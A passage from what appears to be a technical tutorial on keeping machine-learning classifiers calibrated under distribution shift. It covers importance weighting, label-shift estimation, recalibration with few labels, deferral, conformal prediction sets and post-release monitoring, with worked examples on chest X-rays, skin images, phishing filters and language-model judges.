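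Importance weighting would correct the earlier pneumonia model. Among X-rays with an output of 0.8, the share of adults rose from 50% to 90%, so each adult gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each child a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Among 100 such source X-rays, 30 of the 50 adults and all 50 children had pneumonia, so the weighted number of positives is 30 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 64. The weights add up to 100, so the corrected probability is 64 / 100 = 0.64, which is the true share at the new hospital.

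The team rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If c(x) is that classifier's probability that x is a target input, and there are nₛ source and nₜ target inputs, then:

w(x) = (nₛ / nₜ) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The odds c / (1 − c) measure how common the input is in the target sample relative to the source sample, and nₛ / nₜ corrects for the sizes of the samples. With 500 adults among 1,000 source X-rays and 450 among 500 target X-rays, c is 450 / 950 for adults. The odds are 0.9, and multiplying them by 1,000 / 500 gives the correct weight of 1.8. The second classifier must give well-calibrated probabilities, or the weights will be wrong.

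Unequal weights make the labels less informative. The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², estimates how many equally weighted labels would give the same information. Suppose 5 of 100 labelled source X-rays come from portable machines, but 81% of X-rays at the new hospital do. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2, and each of the other 95 gets 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. The effective sample size is 100² / (5 × 16.2² + 95 × 0.2²), or about 8, and the correction depends mostly on the five portable X-rays.

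Afrin and Shihab list four possible reasons why importance weighting fails in practice:

- The labels depend on the inputs differently in the target data, so covariate shift does not hold.
- Some target inputs have no counterpart in the source data.
- The estimated weights are wrong.
- There are too few data, or the method limits the weights too strongly.

A common remedy for extreme weights is to cap them. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) replaces weights outside the middle 90% with the nearest value inside that range. Another remedy, discussed in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example above, taking square roots would increase the effective sample size from 8 to 39, but it would also reduce portable machines' share of the total weight from 81% to 32%. The correction would therefore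 be more stable but would correct for the wrong mix of machines.

Lack of overlap is harder to fix. A classifier that receives whole images may separate two hospitals perfectly by markings in a corner, even if the patients are similar. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the weights from learned features instead of the original inputs, which could help if the features leave out such markings. But the features must keep everything that affects the true rate. If they did not distinguish adults from children in the pneumonia example, every weight would be 1 and the output would stay at 0.8.

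### Estimating new class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the team can correct the model with the odds rule once it knows the new class frequencies. Hospital records sometimes provide them. Otherwise, the team can estimate them from unlabelled images, because the network's rates of right and wrong answers within each class don't change.

Suppose the network classifies 90% of urgent X-rays and 15% of non-urgent ones as urgent in the first hospital's labelled data. At the second hospital it classifies 37.5% of all X-rays as urgent. If the true share of urgent cases is q, then:

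0.90 × q + 0.15 × (1 − q) = 0.375, so q = 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30

With more classes, the method solves one such equation per class, using a table called the confusion matrix that shows how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Measurement errors affect the estimate more when the model separates the classes poorly. Here, an error of one percentage point in the 37.5% changes q by 0.013, but if the two rates were 50% and 40%, it would change q by 0.10. If the network classified 10% of a large sample as urgent, q would be negative (−0.07), so label shift alone could not explain the change.

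Expectation-maximisation uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. It starts with the source frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Adjust every unlabelled case's original probabilities with the odds rule, using the current estimate of the class frequencies.
2. Average the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate.

For example, suppose half of the source cases are positive, and a calibrated model outputs 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. In the target data, 30% of cases get 0.9 and 70% get 0.1. The first estimate is the average output, 0.34. Later rounds give 0.28, 0.26 and 0.26, and the estimates settle at 0.25. At that frequency, the odds rule turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.04, and the average of the adjusted probabilities is again 0.25.

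Expectation-maximisation depends heavily on good calibration on the source data. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, compared it with a confusion-matrix method on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered class frequencies. Each method had 1,000 labelled source images, and the error is the mean squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old frequencies:

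| Recalibration on source data | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0196 | 0.0061 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0135 | 0.0068 |
| A weight and a bias term for each class | 0.0028 | 0.0074 |

A team should therefore recalibrate with bias terms on source data before using expectation-maximisation. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) supports the same order for the final correction. It shows that the best recalibration under label shift is the best recalibration on source data followed by a correction for the new class frequencies. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, estimated and true frequencies gave almost the same result, with nearly perfect calibration in both cases.

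Zhang and colleagues warn that adjusting predictions to the new class frequencies did not consistently improve them. Under the most severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but the share of each class that the model recognised, averaged across classes, fell considerably. A correct adjustment lowers the probability of classes that have become rare, so the model predicts them less often, and the fall is not evidence of worse calibration. It does matter if the rare class is the dangerous one and the system acts on the most probable class instead of using a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

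Under the same label shift assumption, a team can estimate a model's calibration error without target labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) does this by reusing the distribution of the model's outputs within each source class. But a low estimate is not evidence that label shift holds, because the method assumes it.

### Setting a threshold from unlabelled scores

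Some methods make an assumption about the model's scores instead of the data. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on phishing detectors. They trained several detectors on older public email collections and set thresholds meant to flag 1% of legitimate mail. On DataPhish 2025, a newer collection of emails written by people and language models, detectors tuned on one of the older collections flagged 20–23% of legitimate mail. The detectors still ranked phishing above legitimate mail well, so the problem was the threshold. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

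The label-free remedy fits two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled new mail. It treats the lower curve as legitimate mail and sets the threshold so that 1% of that curve lies above it. This works if the scores form two bell-shaped groups.

On DataPhish, the trained detectors still flagged 5–10% of legitimate mail when the original training mail came from two of the three older collections. With the third, the best detector flagged only 0.8% of legitimate mail but caught only 66% of phishing. The remedy worked better when Hakim and colleagues moved detectors between the older collections. There, the best trained detector flagged between 0.2% and 3.4% of legitimate mail, compared with up to 58% under the old thresholds.

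Label-free thresholds also did harm where the original ones were adequate. Hakim and colleagues' own detector scores an email by its similarity to known phishing. In three of the six moves between older collections, its original threshold flagged at most 0.1% of legitimate mail, and the label-free threshold raised this to 1.7–1.8%, above the 1% limit. Detectors with thresholds set on labelled mail from the same collection as the test mail flagged 0.8–1.6%. Hakim and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold without labels when nothing else is available, and recalibrating on the organisation's own labelled mail once it exists.

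### A test with 16 target labels

Afrin and Shihab compared label-free corrections with using a few target labels. They used 13 language models as judges. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct that answer was. The tests covered eight task domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation, with 40 items each. A transfer takes a correction from one domain to another, so each judge has 8 × 7 = 56 transfers. They repeated the tests for the eight main judges on answers from a second model, bringing the total to 1,176 transfers.

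The first tests used artificial shifts of known types. Where importance weighting should matter most, it lowered the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, almost the same as with the true weights. Platt scaling recalibrates a model by multiplying its log odds by one fitted number and adding another. When only the relationship between scores and labels changed, the Brier score was about 0.31 with or without weighting. Under pure label shift, expectation-maximisation lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true class frequencies would have lowered it to 0.173.

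The results on real domains were much less encouraging. The harm rate below is the share of transfers in which the correction gave a worse Brier score on the target test items than the judge's original scores did. The table covers the main 448 transfers, from eight judges:

| Correction | Labels used | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | −0.147 | 0.13 |
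| Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 source | −0.078 | 0.33 |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling, then expectation-maximisation | 24 source | +0.023 | 0.49 |
| One temperature for all other domains | 168 source | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target | −0.171 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 16 target | −0.136 | 0.12 |

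Importance weighting made no difference because the domains barely overlapped. The second classifier usually separated source text from target text perfectly, and the capped weights were almost equal, which gave an effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. A value this high can mean that the weighting did nothing, so a team should also check how well the second classifier separates the two samples. Expectation-maximisation did harm because the change between domains wasn't a pure label shift.

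The fall in the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.09 reflects both a switch from source labels to target labels and a switch from Platt scaling to temperature scaling. When Platt scaling was used throughout, target labels lowered the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. When temperature scaling was used throughout, they lowered it only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the 95% intervals for those two rates overlap almost completely. The test is therefore strong evidence against reusing a source-fitted Platt map in a new domain, but weak evidence that 16 target labels improve on a temperature fitted on source labels.

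A low harm rate also doesn't mean that the judges became reliable. Their original scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Temperature scaling on target labels brought the average to about 0.243, so most of the gain may have come from moving very confident scores towards 0.5. Platt scaling can fail in a way that temperature scaling can't, by giving nearly the same probability to every answer, as it did in about 20% of the source fits. If that probability is 0.9 and only 20% of the target answers are correct, the Brier score is 0.65.

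The main pattern held for the second set of answers, with harm rates of 0.05 for temperature scaling on target labels and 0.24 for Platt scaling on source labels. A poor correction is more likely to harm a model that is already close to calibrated. Four newer judges had better scores before recalibration, and Platt scaling on source labels made their scores worse in 55% of transfers.

The study is a preprint. Each transfer has only 24 test items, so a correction can count as harmful by chance. In two of the eight domains, the labels came from word overlap with a reference, and a small language model labeled the borderline cases. The judges wrote their probabilities as text, so the results may not apply to image classifiers that output raw scores.

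### How many numbers to fit

A simple map is better when there are few labels, because each fitted parameter also picks up some chance variation. By a standard large-sample approximation, each one raises the log loss on new cases by an average of 1 / (2n), where n is the number of labels. The increase is about 0.03 with 16 labels and 0.001 with 500. A second parameter is worth fitting only if it reduces the log loss by more than this increase.

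If the share of urgent cases seen by the X-ray network rises from 20% to 30%, the right correction adds 0.54 to the log odds of "urgent". Suppose the average of p × (1 − p) over the network's probabilities is 0.1. Leaving out the correction raises log loss by roughly ½ × 0.54² × 0.1 = 0.015, so fitting it starts to reduce log loss at about 35 labels. If hospital records show the new share of urgent cases, the team can apply the same correction without fitting anything.

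A single fitted number can be a temperature or a constant added to the log odds. The constant is the better choice under label shift, and it removed most of the ECE in the loan models of Shoeibi and colleagues. Temperature scaling suits a model whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions. With very small samples, the team should forbid temperatures below 1, because the sample may well contain no mistakes. If a network is right on 95% of cases, 44% of random samples of 16 contain none.

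*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how the ECE of different recalibration maps, averaged over groups of similar decisions, changed with the number of labelled items per group. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.089 with 10 items per group and only improved to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling from 40 items and reached 0.046 with 320. Isotonic regression needed 80 items to match the ECE of Platt scaling with 20. These figures come from one model without distribution shift, so they are a rough guide.

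*Labels in Extremes* (2024) also recommends Platt scaling over isotonic regression for small samples, because a flexible step function can overfit. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that, with only tens of labels and one very rare class, isotonic regression worked better as part of a method for estimating a classifier's performance. This is indirect evidence about calibration, but it shows that the number of labels alone isn't enough to choose between the two methods.

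A reasonable starting point is to fit a single parameter with fewer than about 50 labels, use Platt scaling with one or two hundred, and use isotonic regression with many hundreds. The number of examples of the rarer outcome matters most. If a model is 97% accurate, 200 labels contain only about six mistakes. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits each map on part of the labels and scores it on the rest, can check whether a more flexible map is worthwhile.

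### A procedure for the second hospital

The following procedure applies to the X-ray network, whether it is a single model or an ensemble with averaged probabilities.

1. Collect labels for all kinds of X-rays. On the first evening, the only labels are for X-rays that the network sent for a prompt reading. A map fitted to these would be based on none of the cases that the system handles automatically. The team should wait until the routine queue has been read, and readers should not see the network's answer before giving their own.

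2. Sample at random across patients, machines and days, and label more cases near the threshold if labels are expensive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays lie near the threshold. The team labels all 50 and a random 100 of the other 950, then gives each of those 100 a weight of 9.5 so that the sample represents the whole hospital. The effective sample size of the 150 labels is about 110.

3. Set some patients aside for checking. A few dozen labels can fit a temperature, but telling an accuracy of 0.90 from a confidence of 0.95 takes about 185 labels near the threshold, so most of the labels should eventually go to checking. With only a few dozen in total, it is better to use them all for fitting, score the map by cross-validation, and keep radiologists reading every X-ray promptly. Afrin and Shihab tried using target labels to prove that an old map had failed, and their test detected only 13% of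 bad maps even with 1,024 labels.

4. Fit the simplest map that addresses the likely shift. If records show only a change in the share of urgent cases, that is a constant. If the network is overconfident about both classes, it is a temperature.

5. Compare the new map with the old one on the patients set aside, using log loss, the signed gap near the threshold and the cost of the resulting decisions. A better Brier score isn't enough. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, Platt scaling fitted on other domains improved Brier scores on average but raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many scores below the threshold for accepting an answer.

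6. Keep the old map if the new one is not better by more than chance would explain, or if the two hospitals label urgency differently and have not agreed on a definition. Keep it at the first hospital in any case, since nothing has changed there. If the old map breaches the limit on the signed gap and no new map is reliable yet, the team should use the fallback.

7. Consider retraining if calibration stays poor after recalibration. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest training a second model on local labels and comparing the two on the same local cases. They treat an AUC advantage of 0.05 or more for the local model as a sign that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, although they have not validated that cut-off as a rule for action. In their loan data the advantage was below 0.02, so recalibration was the more sensible repair to try before retraining.

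## Deferring to people and giving sets of answers

Until the X-ray team has enough local labels to recalibrate, it can't be sure that predictions with a probability of 0.95 are correct 95% of the time at the second hospital. The system can send uncertain cases to a person or give a set of possible answers instead of one. With either method, the team can work out an error rate in advance from calibration data, but that rate may not hold once the data change.

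### Choosing which cases to defer

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and defers every other case. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers, and the relevant error rate is the one among those cases.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 500 of 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.98, 300 a confidence of 0.90 and 200 a confidence of 0.70. One shift lowers its accuracy at these levels to 90%, 75% and 50%. A different shift lowers accuracy to 77.5% at every level. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 77.5% under both, but they affect deferral differently:

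| Lowest confidence answered | Answer rate | Error among answered, source data | Error after a shift that keeps the ranking | Error after a shift that destroys the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 5% | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 2% | 10% | 22.5% |

On source data, the team can predict the error rate from the probabilities alone. Cases at or above 0.90 have an average confidence of 0.95, so 5% of the answers should be wrong. This prediction fails under both shifts. A higher threshold still lowers the error rate if correct answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and a team with some local labels can then look for an acceptable threshold. Without that ranking, no threshold does better than answering everything. Deferral therefore needs a good ranking to be useful, and calibration as well if the team wants to know the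 error rate without local labels.

The table leaves out the deferred cases. At a threshold of 0.90, people review 200 of every 1,000 cases, and if they get 10% of these wrong, they add 20 errors to the model's 40. Reviewers may do worse on these cases than on their usual work because the model tends to defer the hard ones. Distribution shift can also increase their workload. If falling confidence cuts the answer rate from 80% to 60%, the number of reviews doubles.

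### How deferral performs under shift

In the satellite benchmark, Lehmann and colleagues let each model defer the 10% of images on which it was least confident. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the degradation increased. At the highest cloud strength, the models still had to answer 90% of the images, and their average accuracy over all images was only 0.15.

Part of this result is arithmetic. On clean images, where accuracy is 0.84, deferring 10% of cases can raise accuracy on the rest to 0.93 if every deferred answer is wrong. When accuracy is 0.15, the same deferral can raise it only to 0.17, so a system that is wrong on 85% of cases has to defer far more than 10% of them.

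A better measure of the ranking averages the error over all possible answer rates and subtracts the average that a perfect ranking would give, so 0 is the best score. The satellite models' score rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud strength 3 and 0.201 at strength 5. At the average accuracies in those tests, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.29. The models' ranking was therefore about 25% of the way from perfect to random on clean images, about 50% at strength 3 and about 70% at strength 5. Confidence still helped identify wrong answers on cloudy images, but much less than on clean ones.

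Any ordinary threshold would also have missed some of the errors. On average, 9.9% of the test images had a wrong answer, a confidence above 0.9 and features that the degradation had moved by more than the median amount. The share was 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the photograph encoders.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested deferral on two small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a news story. They fine-tuned each model three times on four tasks and tested it on nine shifted datasets, for 27 tests per model. In one dataset, the options are 77 possible purposes of a bank customer's message.

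They chose each threshold by starting with a strict one and relaxing it for as long as calibration data showed, with 90% confidence, that the error among answered cases was below 10%. If new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the true error is at most 10% with at least 90% probability.

Under shift, when the model answered only if its highest probability passed a threshold, error among answered cases exceeded the 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 5 of 27 with the larger one. A learned score that combined the highest probability with other signals, including its lead over the second-highest and the number of options, exceeded the limit in 5 tests with the smaller model and 3 with the larger one. For the smaller model, the learned score reduced the average error among answered cases from 16.0% to 6.4%, while the answer rate fell only from 43%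 to 38%.

The two scores were almost equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the improvement did not come from better ranking. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options. This is a calibration problem, and the learned score partly corrected it. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, the ranking itself failed. The smaller model was wrong 30–60% of the time even among the 5% of answers with the highest confidence.

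With a stricter error limit of 5% and thresholds fitted only on source data, the smaller model deferred every shifted case and the larger one deferred all but 1.4%. One reason is the number of calibration cases, since it takes 45 answered cases, even with no mistakes, to show with 90% confidence that the error is below 5%. The 27 tests reuse the same cases across training runs, so they aren't 27 independent results.

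### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, a separate detector could flag those inputs and send them to a person. The detector's usefulness depends on whether unfamiliar inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested whether uncertainty scores can identify patients unlike those in the training data. Their models predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They left groups out of the training data, such as patients with epilepsy or those admitted in an emergency, and checked whether the models were more uncertain about these patients than about familiar ones. The methods included ensembles, dropout at test time and temperature scaling. None reliably identified any group except newborns, who differed most from the training patients.

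The models also failed on corrupted records. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input by up to 10,000, most of the networks gave more confident predictions. This would be expected if a huge input produces a huge raw score, which softmax turns into a probability close to 0 or 1. Two models that learned what typical records look like, instead of predicting deaths, were much better at detecting corrupted values. They were also the best at telling patients in one database from those in another, but they too missed most of the patient groups.

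These tests show that detectors can miss unfamiliar patients, but a missed group does harm only if the model's predictions for it are worse. Saeed and colleagues tested directly whether an input's distance from its nearest neighbours in the source data could rank wrong answers above right ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 (chance) for the larger one. Scores based on the models' probabilities reached between 0.75 and 0.81.

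Distance did so poorly because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some hard questions closely resembled the source data. Adding distance to the learned score made deferral less reliable. Across limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the number of tests out of 81 that exceeded their limit rose from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

However, probabilities can't replace a detector for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from some of the questions, so every remaining answer was wrong. With the learned score and a limit of 10%, the smaller model still answered 64% of these questions and the larger one 83%.

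A detector can therefore give an extra reason to defer, but an input that passes it isn't necessarily safe. The X-ray team should judge a detector at the held-out hospital by whether the model makes errors more often on flagged X-rays than on the others. A detector that only recognised the new hospital would flag every X-ray from it.

### Building a prediction set

A prediction set lists the answers that remain plausible. Split conformal prediction is the standard way to build one so that it contains the true answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a network sorts skin images into harmless moles, melanomas and other conditions, and the team accepts a miss rate α of 0.10:

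1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training, here 999.
2. Give each of these images a score equal to 1 minus the network's probability for the true class. A melanoma to which the network gave a melanoma probability of 0.85 gets a score of 0.15.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is rank 900. Suppose the score at that rank is 0.72.
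4. For a new image, include every class with a score of at most 0.72, which means a probability of at least 0.28.

If a new image gets probabilities of 0.55 for a mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.15 for other conditions, the set contains mole and melanoma. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it contains only mole.

The set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable. Images are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they are drawn independently from one distribution. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than the threshold.

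The proof works for any network, however inaccurate, and for any number of calibration cases. A poor network gets larger sets, and with fewer than nine calibration cases at α = 0.10, every set has to contain all the classes. The 90% coverage is an average over the calibration sets the team might have collected. For one particular calibration set, the true coverage varies randomly around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for 999 cases and 0.03 for 99.

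### What coverage does not guarantee

Good coverage isn't evidence that a network is calibrated. Suppose a team divides the raw scores of a two-class network by 2 and then repeats all four steps. The probabilities change, but the order of the cases doesn't, so the sets stay the same. Split conformal prediction therefore gives 90% coverage whether the network is calibrated or badly overconfident, and a doctor who reads the probabilities may still be misled by them.

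Coverage is also an average over all cases. If adults make up 80% of patients and have 95% coverage, and children make up 20% and have 70% coverage, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The team can fit a separate threshold for each group, which guarantees coverage within each group as long as its calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable. This requires labeled cases from each group.

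The coverage guarantee for prediction sets does not limit the error of a system that answers only when the set contains a single class and defers otherwise. Suppose a two-class model has 90% coverage over 1,000 cases, and 600 of its sets contain both classes while 400 contain one. Sets with both classes always include the correct class, so all 100 misses are among the 400 answered cases, and the error there is 25%. When Saeed and colleagues tested this rule under shift, the error among answered cases exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests with the smaller model and 9 of 27 with the larger one. The error averaged 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger one.

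The X-ray team can get a more useful guarantee by fitting a threshold on urgent X-rays alone, with a miss rate of 5%. An X-ray joins the routine queue only if its set leaves out "urgent", so on average at most 5% of urgent X-rays end up there. This guarantee also holds under a pure label shift. The 5% is a share of all urgent X-rays, not of the queue. If 300 of 1,000 X-rays are urgent and 500 join the queue, on average at most 15 of those 500, or 3%, would be urgent.

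### Adjusting prediction sets for shift

Most shifts break exchangeability. Suppose clinic cameras took 90% of the skin images in the calibration set and phones took 10%. At the threshold of 0.72, the sets omit the true class for 5% of clinic images and 55% of phone images, or 10% overall. If phones take half of the images after deployment, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), corrects the threshold with importance weights. Each clinic image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each phone image 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The new threshold is the score with 10% of the total weight above it, instead of 10% of the images. Suppose 2% of clinic images and 18% of phone images score above 0.90. The weighted average is 10%, so 0.90 is the new threshold, and a class now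 needs a probability of only 0.10 to be included. The image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets a set of all three classes. Coverage is back to 90% on average, but 98% for clinic images and 82% for phone images.

The exact method adds the new image's own weight to the total, as if its score were above any threshold. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the set must contain every class. This protects coverage when almost no calibration case resembles the new one, but the set gives no information.

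Under label shift, the weight depends on the class instead of the input. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) tested such weights on simulated data where the model predicts a number, so the prediction set is an interval. As the shift grew, the coverage of ordinary intervals fell from 90% to 83.9%, while that of weighted intervals stayed at 90%. The weights alone restored coverage, and prediction quality affected only the intervals' width. In one experiment with little training data, adjusting the model better made the intervals up to 43% narrower.

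Choi used the true weights. In practice, concept shift or wrong estimates of the weights can undo the guarantee, as they can undo recalibration with importance weights.

Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the type of shift in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method changes the working level, the value of α used to build the next set, after each true label arrives:

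new level = old level + step × (target miss rate − miss), where miss is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it.

With a target miss rate of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so the next set is larger. If that set contains the true answer, the level rises to 0.055 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.06. Nine hits undo one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 1 in 10.

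The guarantee follows from limits on the level. If the level is 0 or lower, the set contains every class and can't miss. If it is 1 or higher, the set is empty and always misses. In both cases the next update moves the level back toward the range from 0 to 1, so it stays between −0.05 and 1.05. Since the level starts at 0.10, its net change is at most 0.95. Adding up the updates shows that this change equals 0.05 times the difference between the expected and actual number of misses, so that difference is at most 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. In 1,000 cases there will be between 81 and 119 misses, whatever the shift.

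This guarantee covers only the average over time. All the misses could be among children, or in the first weeks after a new scanner arrives. The sets could also be useless, since a system that listed every class for 90% of cases and none for the rest would meet a 10% target miss rate. A larger step size makes the method adapt faster to a shift but also makes the size of the sets vary more.

The method also needs the true label of every case, including those the system answered itself. At the second hospital, labels for routine X-rays can take five days to arrive, so the level would lag several days behind a sudden shift.

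### When only the model's settings change

Coverage can fail even if the inputs and labels stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on four tasks with fixed lists of answers, changing only how they ran each model after calibration. They stored the models' weights at 16, 8 or 4 bits per number, because lower precision saves memory. They also set the temperature, which operators often adjust, to 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, for a total of 12 combinations of settings.

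The largest failure was on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, when the models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. The table shows average coverage over the eight models at those settings, with a target of 0.90:

| Dataset | Calibrated at the settings in use | Calibrated at other settings, average | Calibrated at other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
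| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The fall from 0.90 to 0.64 is therefore the worst result among the four datasets at these settings, not a typical one. All eight models have at most about 7 billion parameters, so much larger models might behave differently.

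A case with two options shows how changing the temperature can lower coverage. Suppose the true answer has a raw score 2 points below the wrong one. Its probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. If the threshold fitted at the higher temperature were 0.2, the set would include the true answer at that temperature but leave it out at the lower one. Some changes of settings instead raised coverage above the target.

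If the settings are known, the remedy is to store them with the threshold and repeat the calibration whenever they change. If they can vary without notice, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest fitting a threshold for each combination and always using the highest. They also tested a method that infers the likely settings from the model's output and uses the highest threshold among those. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the eight models:

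| Threshold | Coverage | Options in the average set |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted at other settings | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| Fitted at the settings in use | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| Highest of all 12 | 0.92 | 7.5 |
| Highest among the likely settings | 0.97 | 8.6 |

The method that infers the settings gives larger sets because it splits the permitted 10% miss rate between two errors, a wrong guess about the settings and a missed answer. Taking the highest of all 12 thresholds enlarged the sets only a little on MMLU-Pro, but it can enlarge them much more elsewhere. For one model on DBPedia-14, the average set grew from 3.5 of the 14 classes to 6.0 with the highest threshold and to 10.8 with inferred settings.

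Even with the right threshold, a set on MMLU-Pro contained about seven of at most ten options. Randomly leaving out one of ten options would also give 90% coverage, so a team should check the size of its sets as well as their coverage before relying on them.

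## Monitoring calibration in use and deciding when to update

A release test covers only the machines, patients and labelling rules in its test data. Any of these can change soon after the X-ray network passes, so the result doesn't stay valid for a fixed period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in which models that predicted deaths stayed effective for over a year. But two of the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed were losing calibration in their first six months. A team therefore has to keep measuring after release, and what it can measure depends on when it gets labels.

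| When labels arrive | What the team can watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Within days | Signed gap near the threshold | Needs enough labelled cases |
| After months | The same gap, for older cases | Describes the model as it was months ago |
| Never | Inputs, confidences and estimated accuracy | Can miss a change in what the labels mean |

Late labels can also mislead because some outcomes arrive before others. If a borrower defaults in the second month, the lender learns of it then, but it learns that a loan was repaid only at the end of the term. A monitor that used labels as they arrived would at first include only defaults. The lender should compare predictions with outcomes only for loans old enough to have a final result. The X-ray team should likewise wait until it has all the labels for a given day.

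### Alarms on inputs

A team that has no labels can still compare recent inputs with a reference set and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a limit. For a single number, such as image brightness, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Guan and colleagues also list measures based on the model's outputs, such as its average confidence and how often it predicts each class.

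An alarm on inputs can go off even when calibration hasn't got worse. Suppose the hospital opens a sports clinic and starts X-raying many more young adults. If the network is as well calibrated for them as for everyone else, the signed gap won't change much even though the inputs do. Such alarms are common with large samples. With 10,000 images in each period, the standard test at the 5% level raises an alarm at a difference of only about 0.02 between the distributions.

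Calibration can fail without setting off an input alarm, because concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. Teams therefore need to label some cases occasionally even when no alarm has gone off. An alarm is a good reason to label some recent cases but a poor reason to change the model, because inputs can also shift without harming calibration.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's average confidence. This estimate can't reveal miscalibration, because its error is the signed difference between average confidence and true accuracy, which is what the team wants to measure.

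Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 labelled source images. The method sets the threshold so that 150 of those images, the same as the number of errors, fall below it. If that threshold is 0.62 and 280 of 1,000 new images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 72%. If average confidence on the new images is 0.80, the implied signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is +0.08.

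Garg and colleagues compared the two estimates after temperature scaling on source data. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 4.3 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.0 |
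| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 20.1 |

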